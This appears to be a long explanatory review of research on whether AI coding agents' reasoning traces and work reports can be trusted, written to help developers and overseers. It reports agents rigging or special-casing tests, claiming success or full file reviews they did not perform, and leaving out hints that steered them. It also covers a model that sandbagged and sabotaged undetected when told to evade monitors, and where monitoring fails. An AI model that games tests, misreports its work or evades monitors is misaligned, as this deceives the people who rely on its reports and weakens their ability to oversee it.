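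The clearest result came from the later tasks, where people with the map kept up their pace while the others slowed down by about four and a half minutes. The designers suggest that the map helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, and it was one of many they made.

People used the map in 23 task sessions, and in 12 of those they first used it while the agent was working. But they typed 43 of their 47 requests into the chat, and they wanted diffs and tests to check the code. One participant lost track of the agent during long stretches of work, and another complained that the map didn't show the agent's reasoning. The map shows where a change happened but not why, so it can't replace the reasons in a plan.

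The study also couldn't show whether the map helps developers catch mistakes, because all 48 attempts passed the tests supplied with the tasks. Nobody in the map group would have let the agent make such changes to their own project unconditionally, yet all eight admitted accepting at least some changes during the study without really checking them.

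## Judging whether a stated reason is the real one

An agent can give a sensible reason for a choice, such as simplicity, when it really copied a pattern from another file. Researchers can't tell from the log which reason is the real one, so they have to test for it indirectly.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways a reasoning trace can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all of them. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing makes possible, while the words describe something else. Or it may encode its real reasoning in details that a reader wouldn't notice, such as word choice.

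### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason is the real one by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D." If the model picks D only when it sees the hint, the hint is the most likely cause, and a reasoning trace that argues for D without mentioning the professor leaves out that cause.

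Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could follow such cues without acknowledging them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and found disclosure rates as low as 25%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes both results and extends them to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

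Young gave the models 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. A program then searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
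| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its trace 94.7% of the time, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Models that followed a professor's opinion usually mentioned it in the answer, but those that used information they weren't supposed to have usually mentioned it only in the trace.

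An answer is much shorter than a trace and leaves out most of its content, so an omission doesn't prove concealment. The word search is also crude, because a trace can contain "source" or "pattern" for unrelated reasons, and a sentence like "the professor suggests D, but let me check" doesn't show whether the model relied on the professor. Young cites a companion study in which the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

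Young also counted every wrong answer that matched a hint, although a model may sometimes have made the same mistake without it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, shows how to allow for this. Suppose a model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint has added 60 percentage points, so it accounts for at least 60 of every 85 choices of D, or about 71%. A monitor that attributes fewer than 71% of those choices to the hint is missing some. The true share may be higher. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint accounts for 80 of every 85 choices, or 94%.

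Exam questions with hints are very different from an agent's normal work, where most information arrives through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue about the user's views. The cue appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

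The researchers set a stricter standard than Young's, under which the trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just mention the user's views in passing. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material.

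Instructions in the system prompt helped only a little. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but the gap for the Qwen 3.5 models narrowed mostly because they became less open about cues in the user's message.

If the pattern holds for code, an agent will more readily write "you asked for the simplest fix" than "I copied the approach from another file". A reviewer often needs to know the second, because the other file may have had a different purpose. But the study used opinion questions, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it. They also used a second model to judge the traces. A different judge found more disclosure for every model, but the same main pattern.

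### Changing the trace

A trace can mention every influence on a decision and still have no effect on it. Researchers test for an effect by altering the trace and checking whether the decision changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. Models could still reach correct answers after these changes, which suggests that those answers didn't depend on the steps the models had written.

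Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran similar tests on two small agents working in a simulated file system. Each agent had to archive every unlocked log file and leave the locked ones alone. From time to time, a background job locked or unlocked a file and reported which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent had to work that out from the history, which stayed in its prompt throughout.

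The researchers stopped the agents at 400 decisions per model and varied what came just before the command. The table shows how often the file an agent tried to move or delete was locked.

| What came before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the agent's reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning the agent had written in a different episode | 82% | 40% |
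| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The agent's own reasoning about this situation | 6% | 4% |

Some of these percentages come from fewer than 30 attempts, but the agent's own reasoning clearly helped. The dots show that extra length alone didn't help. The result with the table of locks is more surprising, because the table contained every fact the agents needed and they still often moved files it listed as locked. The reasoning seems to have helped partly by connecting the facts to a decision.

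Mouseli and Moayedi then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given its own reasoning, and moved it four times when given none. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. It moved the file in 45 pairs when the file was unlocked, so the agent acted on the reasoning and almost ignored the history. Qwen3.5-9B did much the same, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs.

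So in this task, the reasoning trace did influence the agent's action. When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the action changed in just one pair, so the agent appears to have followed the plan at the end of the trace more than the facts at the start. When the file's lock had changed since the start of the episode, swapping the reasoning still changed Qwen3-8B's action but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's.

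Old reasoning could also mislead the agent. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. When the agent acted without reasoning again, it moved the locked file 31 times if its notes were still in the prompt and 10 times if they weren't. A coding agent that wrote "the test database is empty" an hour ago may keep acting on that note after a colleague has loaded data.

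Even a trace that steers the action may not reveal the real reason. A professor's hint could influence what the model writes in its trace without being mentioned there, and the trace could then produce the answer. Cutting the trace would change the answer, so the trace would pass this test, but it would fail the hint test. The models were also small and the task artificial, and Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test whether anyone reading the traces could have caught a bad move in time.

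### When the conclusion doesn't follow

A reader can find some gaps between an agent's stated reasons and its actions without altering anything. For example, the agent may state a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasons, then act on that conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these steps by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can calculate roughly what a player should do.

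Wang's study first compared each agent's stated decision with its actual move. A program searched the agent's text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. By that measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0%. When Wang had the agents write their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent contradictions came from the program, which could misread a sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger". The low rates fit Bouzenia and Pradel's finding that software agents' actions rarely contradict the thought just before them.

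The agents had more trouble making decisions that followed from their reasons. In a separate test, Haiku had to state its chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, and a rule for comparing the two. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the share at 16.7%, and its rule was to raise if the first exceeded the second by more than five percentage points. It called instead, explaining that the hand had "marginal strength".

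Haiku's move differed from the calculated one in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and Wang could classify 653 of these. In about 38%, Haiku started from a poor estimate of the odds. In 33%, it misapplied a rule it had stated correctly, and the rest were close calls. Nearly all of the misapplications (99.5%) were too cautious. Some of this caution may come from the rule itself, since any departure from an instruction to raise is more cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. They were much less common in DeepSeek's reasoning model, where they made up 8% of errors.

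The rule Haiku stated did not decide its move, as anyone who compared the numbers could see. Calling may still have been the better move, because the rule was a simplification. A coding agent might similarly write that changes to a database's structure need a migration script, note that its fix changes the structure, and then create the tables at start-up because it is "a small change". A reviewer doesn't need access to the model's internals to object that the stated policy has no exception for small changes.

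### Predicting behaviour from a trace

A team may only want to know whether an agent has cheated on a test or is about to delete something, rather than everything that influenced it. Guan and colleagues therefore define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict one specified property of an agent's actions. The monitor in their study was usually another model, GPT-5 Thinking. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the reasoning trace. A trace in French may contain everything relevant, but a monitor that can't read French can't use it.

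A later article, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains why a trace can be useful without being complete. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the trace. Similarly, a coding agent's trace needn't record how the agent recognised a Python function. If the trace contains "this test can't pass, so I'll make it always return true", the monitor can tell that the agent is rigging the test.

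*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of evaluation. In the first, researchers plant a hint or make another change to the prompt, as in the studies above, and the monitor must judge whether it influenced the agent. In the second, they give the agent mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and the monitor must find one of those routes in the trace of a correct answer. In the third, the monitor must detect a property that the researchers can establish from the outcome. For example, they give the agent a coding task that cannot be completed honestly. If the code passes its tests, the agent must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find evidence of that. In one trace, the agent considered a trick for getting past a time limit and described it as "arguably cheating". In another, it used a trick without mentioning anything improper, then told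 the user it had implemented the fix.

The basic score combines how often the monitor detects the property when it is present with how often it correctly finds nothing:

**g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate**

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and one that always raises an alarm scores zero. For hint tests, the researchers adjust the true positive rate using the minimum share calculated earlier. For the problems with known solution routes, they count only true positives, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the agent took a wrong route.

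The score doesn't depend on how often an agent misbehaves, so it can be used to compare agents that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many alarms a team would have to read. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones, for a score of 0.81. If 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, it raises nine true alarms and 99 false ones. If 500 are bad, it raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, but the score is still 0.81.

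Guan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were fairly monitorable. A monitor given only the reasoning trace did much better than one given only the agent's actions and final answers, and a monitor given everything generally did best. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor, so a team could sometimes use a smaller model that reasons for longer and get similar performance with better monitorability, though this would take more compute. In many tests, it also helped to ask the agent follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning the agent produced while answering.

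The researchers also checked whether training made traces less informative. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, though it dipped midway through one of them. But when they deliberately rewarded a smaller model for traces that concealed its later actions, the traces became much shorter and eventually included filler such as the single word "Weasel", and the tests detected the change.

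Some dishonesty takes so little reasoning that it leaves little for a monitor to detect. For example, monitors missed cases in which an agent's tools had failed and it claimed to have finished the task. The results for OpenAI's models may also be slightly too favorable, because the monitors came from OpenAI and may have been better at interpreting those models' style of reasoning.

In April 2026, the researchers released most of their test data and corrected a statistical problem. A planted change sometimes appears to affect a model by chance, and the original method counted many of these cases as real effects. One test had seemed to show monitorability falling late in training, when the model had largely stopped showing the behaviour the monitor was looking for. The new method uses some of the answers to choose which cases to include and the rest to calculate the score, so a chance result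 can't affect both.

Traces have also been useful outside the laboratory. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst quoted in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (2026), thinks reading the models' traces was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what happened. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI believes its trace monitoring would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

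Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked models to find security flaws in code. In one model, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with reporting a vulnerability. Suppressing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the model's written reasoning corresponded to something that affected its answer. Even when the written reasoning contains the right information, a monitor may not understand it.

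A panel of three AI judges then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Even with the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, the judges gave the right grade only 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, all three judges accepted the model's argument that hidden null characters in some text would cause a buffer overflow. The argument was wrong because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other much more than the judges agreed with either of them.

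Li and colleagues also studied a monitor that correctly identified when a hint had changed a model's answer. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success didn't show that the trace had helped. Before a team concludes that traces helped it catch a problem, it should check whether the diff and test results would have been enough.

An agent might also write its trace to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the models it tested had little control over their traces, even when told that someone was monitoring them.

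### Summaries in place of traces

Most of these experiments need the raw trace, which many developers never see. Guan and colleagues had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because their providers released only summaries.

Li and colleagues point out that a summary of a model's reasoning may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, which help a reader judge how sure the model was. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. They didn't test any provider's summaries, so their work doesn't show how often this happens.

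In the case of the missing tables, the raw trace might contain: "The routine is probably fine. I should check it. Actually the name is clear enough, move on." A summary might reduce this to "I decided to reuse the existing set-up routine." The summary is true, but it leaves out the developer's best clue to the bug, which is that the agent considered checking the routine and didn't.

Providers have some good reasons for withholding raw traces. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that doesn't appear in the model's answer. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access, such as independent evaluators and accredited researchers. Several companies have already shared raw traces with the evaluation organisation METR for a pilot study of risks. Everyone else has to rely mainly on the providers' own tests, which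 differ too much for easy comparison. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests.

A developer who sees only a summary can use it to decide what to check. For example, if the summary mentions a choice between two databases, the developer can look at the agent's commands to see which one it used. A summary that mentions no doubts is only weak evidence that the agent had none.

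### Reasoning that never becomes text

Traces are informative partly because of how language models work. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, handles text in small pieces called tokens and passes each through a stack of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do before producing the next token. It can continue a computation beyond that limit by writing down intermediate results and using them as input. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text, where somebody could read it.

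A model's "opaque serial depth" is the amount of step-by-step computation it can do without writing anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined the idea, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a specific way to measure it, so that companies can disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

A model can increase this depth by sending each token through the same block of layers several times, a design called a looped transformer or recurrent depth. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used this method in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring traces, and he and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to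 keep the model's reasoning legible. As of October, according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design.

Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that a looped model can still write out its reasoning. Reusing layers adds computation before each token, as extra layers would. The model may need to write out less of its reasoning, but so may a larger model. Kahn, by contrast, writes that the final answer is a looped model's only output in natural language. Raschka's account fits better with the evidence on Astra, which does produce a trace. The concern is how much the model can now work out between written steps.

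*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that OpenAI may have built in a "dial" for the amount of looping, which is set low for now but which the company could easily turn up. Several experts told Kahn they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

OpenAI's test results are better supported than the reports about Astra's design. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes commit sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal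 monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the full safety report, repeats these findings. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor at most lengths of output, even when the monitor sees everything.

These tests show what Astra can do when told to evade monitors, rather than what it does in ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading traces, a model with less revealing traces would receive fewer even if it behaved no better.

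The results also don't show that looping caused the decline. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding that Astra can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without writing any reasoning, which could come from looping, greater general ability, or both. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier ones, though the company considers the traces legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

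This means a software team's traces can become less informative after a model upgrade without looking any different. The new model may write the same paragraph about the set-up routine but compare more of the alternatives without writing the comparison down.

### What a developer may infer

An agent that gives a reason is usually making two claims. If it writes "I reused the set-up routine because it creates every table," it claims that the routine creates every table and that this is why it reused the routine. The developer can check the first claim by running the routine, since its truth doesn't depend on what went on inside the model. That check is usually enough to decide whether to merge the change.

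Whether the stated reason is the real one matters when the developer wants to predict what the agent will do next. Suppose the agent says it skipped the migration script because the tables rarely change. A developer who believes this might let it handle the next database on its own, expecting it to write a script if those tables change often. If the agent actually skipped the script because it was copying a nearby file, it could do the same in a project where skipping the script does harm.

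A developer can learn more from an influence the agent mentions than from one it leaves out. If the agent writes that it followed the pattern in another file, it has at least noticed the file, and the developer can check whether the pattern applies. If the agent doesn't mention the file, the file may still have influenced it, especially since the agent read it through a tool. For the same reason, asking "which files or instructions suggested this approach?" is better than asking "why did you do this?", although the agent may still leave something out.

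Reasons the agent writes just before acting deserve somewhat more weight than those it gives when asked the next day. The earlier text could influence the action, as it did in the locked-file experiment, while a later explanation can only be a reconstruction. A team can also have the agent put its decision on a separate line, so that nobody mistakes an option it considered for the one it chose.

When the real reason matters enough, the developer can run a small version of the hint test, which doesn't require a trace. They start a fresh session with the same request and code, but without the file they suspect. Models vary from run to run, so one run with the file and one without prove little. Suppose the agent chooses start-up initialisation in nine of ten runs with the file and three of ten without it. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. By the calculation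 used for the professor's hint, the file would account for roughly six or more of the nine choices, though ten runs of each kind are too few for a precise figure. If the agent gave "simplicity" as its reason each time, its explanation left out something important.

The developer can test the stated reason in the same way, by telling a fresh session that the tables will change every month. If the agent still chooses start-up initialisation and still calls it the best choice for tables that rarely change, the developer shouldn't rely on that reason to predict its behaviour. These experiments show what the agent tends to do across many runs, but they can't establish what caused the decision already in the pull request. They are too slow for everyday changes, but they make sense before a team, persuaded by an agent's explanations, gives it standing permission to change databases.

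## Checking the agent's report of its work

A developer who gives an agent a task in the evening and returns in the morning has seen none of the steps in between. The diff shows what changed in the code, but only the agent's report covers which tests it ran, their results, and whether the change reached the right place. Some developers accept the work without opening the diff. Later sessions also build on the report, so a wrong claim that the first reader misses may never be caught.

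An agent's report of its work is easier to check than its motives. If the agent says "I ran the tests and they passed", the log of tool calls usually shows whether that happened. But Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records didn't show what state the work was in.

### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues looked for conversations in which a developer challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

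| Category | Share of claims | Example | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and wrote "Done", but had pushed to the wrong repository | Which required result did the agent establish, and under what conditions? |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 | What does the full output show? |
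| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence, but its tests hadn't ruled out the others | What rules out other causes? |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new release "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old one | Does the evidence come from this version? |

The missing database tables are a case of overstated success, because the agent did add the calls to the set-up routine but was wrong about what they would achieve. Yang and colleagues describe the mistake as treating an intermediate result as proof that something works. In a similar case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it had to connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

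Agents also overstated success by reporting a whole job as done when they had finished only part of it. One updated a form and wrote "All changes are in place", but it hadn't touched separate controls on the same page. Others wrote code that worked except under a condition they had promised to handle.

Most of these agents had done real work, so a reviewer who asks only whether the tests passed will get a true and reassuring answer. The 225 tests did pass, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from them.

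The shares in the table depend heavily on how Yang and colleagues found the claims. A user had to notice each problem and the agent had to admit it. Users easily notice a page that still doesn't work, but are less likely to notice a wrong count or a mistaken theory about a bug that has gone away. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all inaccurate claims.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times mostly measure how long the agent and its tools ran, not how long the developer worked. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though software that still doesn't work would annoy people even if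 the agent had reported its work accurately.

### How common inaccurate reports are

To estimate how often reports are wrong, Yang and colleagues also examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one inaccurate claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained more than one.

This doesn't mean that 37% of the work was bad, because the count includes claims that were merely unsupported, and a wrong file total counts as much as a false claim that a fix is live. The published results for the automated detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 individual claims were inaccurate, or roughly one in five. Reports averaged about six checkable claims, so a single bad one was often enough to put a report among the 37%.

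Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common.

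This data includes only episodes with an objection, so it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. The same rule affects another of the paper's findings, that 91.49% of the problems visibly resolved in the conversation needed the developer to push back first. Agents may correct many mistakes before anyone objects, but the method mostly excludes those.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of the episodes involved inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more reliably than honest reporting. Part of the rise could also come from a shift in the data toward command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports made up a larger share of the episodes than in code editors (26.66% against 20.36%). Within each type of session, the rise isn't statistically significant.

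### Descriptions that don't match the code

Pull request descriptions are also work reports, and software can compare thousands of them with the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong, Pinna and colleagues scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents. The score reflects whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the kind of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly didn't match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

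Two people classified 432 descriptions that didn't fully match the agent's changes. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text.

The true rate of mismatches could be well above 1.7%, because the score misses many of them. Judging by its published accuracy figures, the score found 23 of the 42 clearly wrong descriptions in a hand-labelled sample of 600 pull requests, and flagged eight others by mistake. A description can also match the diff and still be wrong about what the code does. The report on the database fix would probably have passed, because the agent had added the calls.

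Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, against 16.0 for the others. Much of the gap in acceptance comes from one agent, Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches. Reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Mismatched descriptions were still associated with lower acceptance after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but this doesn't show that better descriptions would get more changes accepted.

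Other comparisons suggest that most descriptions fit the code reasonably well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their diffs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents' descriptions of individual commits (the smaller saved changes within a pull request) scored slightly higher for similarity than people's, at 0.72 against 0.68, but their summaries of whole pull requests scored slightly lower, at 0.86 against 0.88. However, both papers measured similarity, and a description can closely resemble a change while overstating what it achieves.

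### When an agent claims to have read everything

Software can check exactly whether an agent read the files it was supposed to review. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests agents' claims to have read the files they were assigned. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, such as a security audit of 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The agent has to write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped the review. Each set of files contains one to four planted defects.

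A file counts as "touched" if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent through a tool call. This is a generous standard, since one line is enough even for a long file. Lines read by subagents, helper agents that are given parts of the job, also count. If the agent leaves any file untouched, its review is incomplete. A second model then reads the agent's report and sorts it into one of three groups. An admission discloses that the review was incomplete. An omission doesn't mention the gap but makes no false claim of a full review. An explicit overclaim falsely states that the agent read everything.

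The researchers ran 12 models through the tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, with an admission | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, with an omission | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, with an explicit overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the reviews, 67.9% were incomplete, and 80.4% of those came with a report that misled by omission or explicit overclaim. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had looked inside only 136. Agents were sometimes candid. Claude Opus 5 once reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group it hadn't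 read.

Omissions matter when comparing models. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only eight of 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 36, so a check for false statements alone would make Grok look much more honest. But Grok also failed to mention the gap in 54 runs, which Opus never did. In total, 76% of Grok's incomplete reviews were misleading in one of these ways, compared with 59% of Opus's.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). The missed defects were mostly in lines the agents hadn't read, so the false claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, though their readers knew that someone still had to finish the review. The higher miss rate was partly because many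 of those runs involved the proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot.

An agent that truthfully reports reading a file may still not have read it carefully. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one flawed proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also made incomplete reviews far less common, so the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which is the result Smyth and colleagues emphasise. A developer would be better off requiring subagents for this kind of job, while being even more suspicious of any review that turned out to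 be incomplete.

These rates probably don't apply to an ordinary bug fix. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus.

### Why smaller tests found fewer hidden failures

In other experiments, agents have been much more open about their failures. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude models programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, because a test contradicted the instructions. In 55 runs, a model passed the faulty test by adding a special case for it. Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the model had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Before Ghosh asked, they had mentioned it in only two runs, mostly because they had written little or nothing for the user to read.

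In an earlier pilot, a small model made 36 attempts at impossible tasks and never hid a failure. In 23 attempts it reported that it hadn't finished, and in the other 13 it claimed to be done but disclosed the problem. In nine of those 13, it had changed the contradictory test and said so. A check of the model's actions alone would have counted all nine as lies. With only 36 attempts, though, the true rate of hidden failure could be as high as about 8%.

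*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 14 combinations of models and agent software on small repositories that offered a tempting shortcut. Most never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. The paper also compared each final message with the command log, looking for cases where an agent said tests had passed when it hadn't run them, didn't mention a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) found that agents claimed completion while failing more than half of the hidden tests in only 11 of 504 steps. In all 11, the agent's own tests had passed.

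Differences in the tasks explain much of the gap between these results and OverclaimBench's. A test that contradicts the instructions is a single, obvious problem, and an agent that works around it has something specific to disclose. An agent that skips 60 files in a long review may never come across anything that reminds it that it skipped them. Reading every file is also much more tedious than claiming to have read them.

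The researchers also counted different things. Ghosh's results show how much can depend on whether anyone asks for a report.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one inaccurate claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | The agent misreported its work | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
| Gong and colleagues | The description clearly doesn't match the code | 23,247 pull requests | 1.7% |
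| Smyth and colleagues | A misleading account of what the agent read | 1,140 long reviews | 54.6% |
| Ghosh, before asking for a report | The special case goes unmentioned | 55 runs with a special case | 96% |
| Ghosh, after asking for a report | The special case goes unmentioned | The same 55 runs | 0% |

But asking isn't always enough. The agents in OverclaimBench also had to explain how they had scoped their reviews, and many answered falsely. Asking an agent for "anything the user should know" may work well for revealing a deliberate workaround but badly for revealing work it didn't do.

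Reviewers can usually believe an agent when it admits to a problem. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, found nine reports that the records didn't support. In all nine, the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but reviewers should probably spend most of their checking time on claims of success.

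### Checking a report claim by claim

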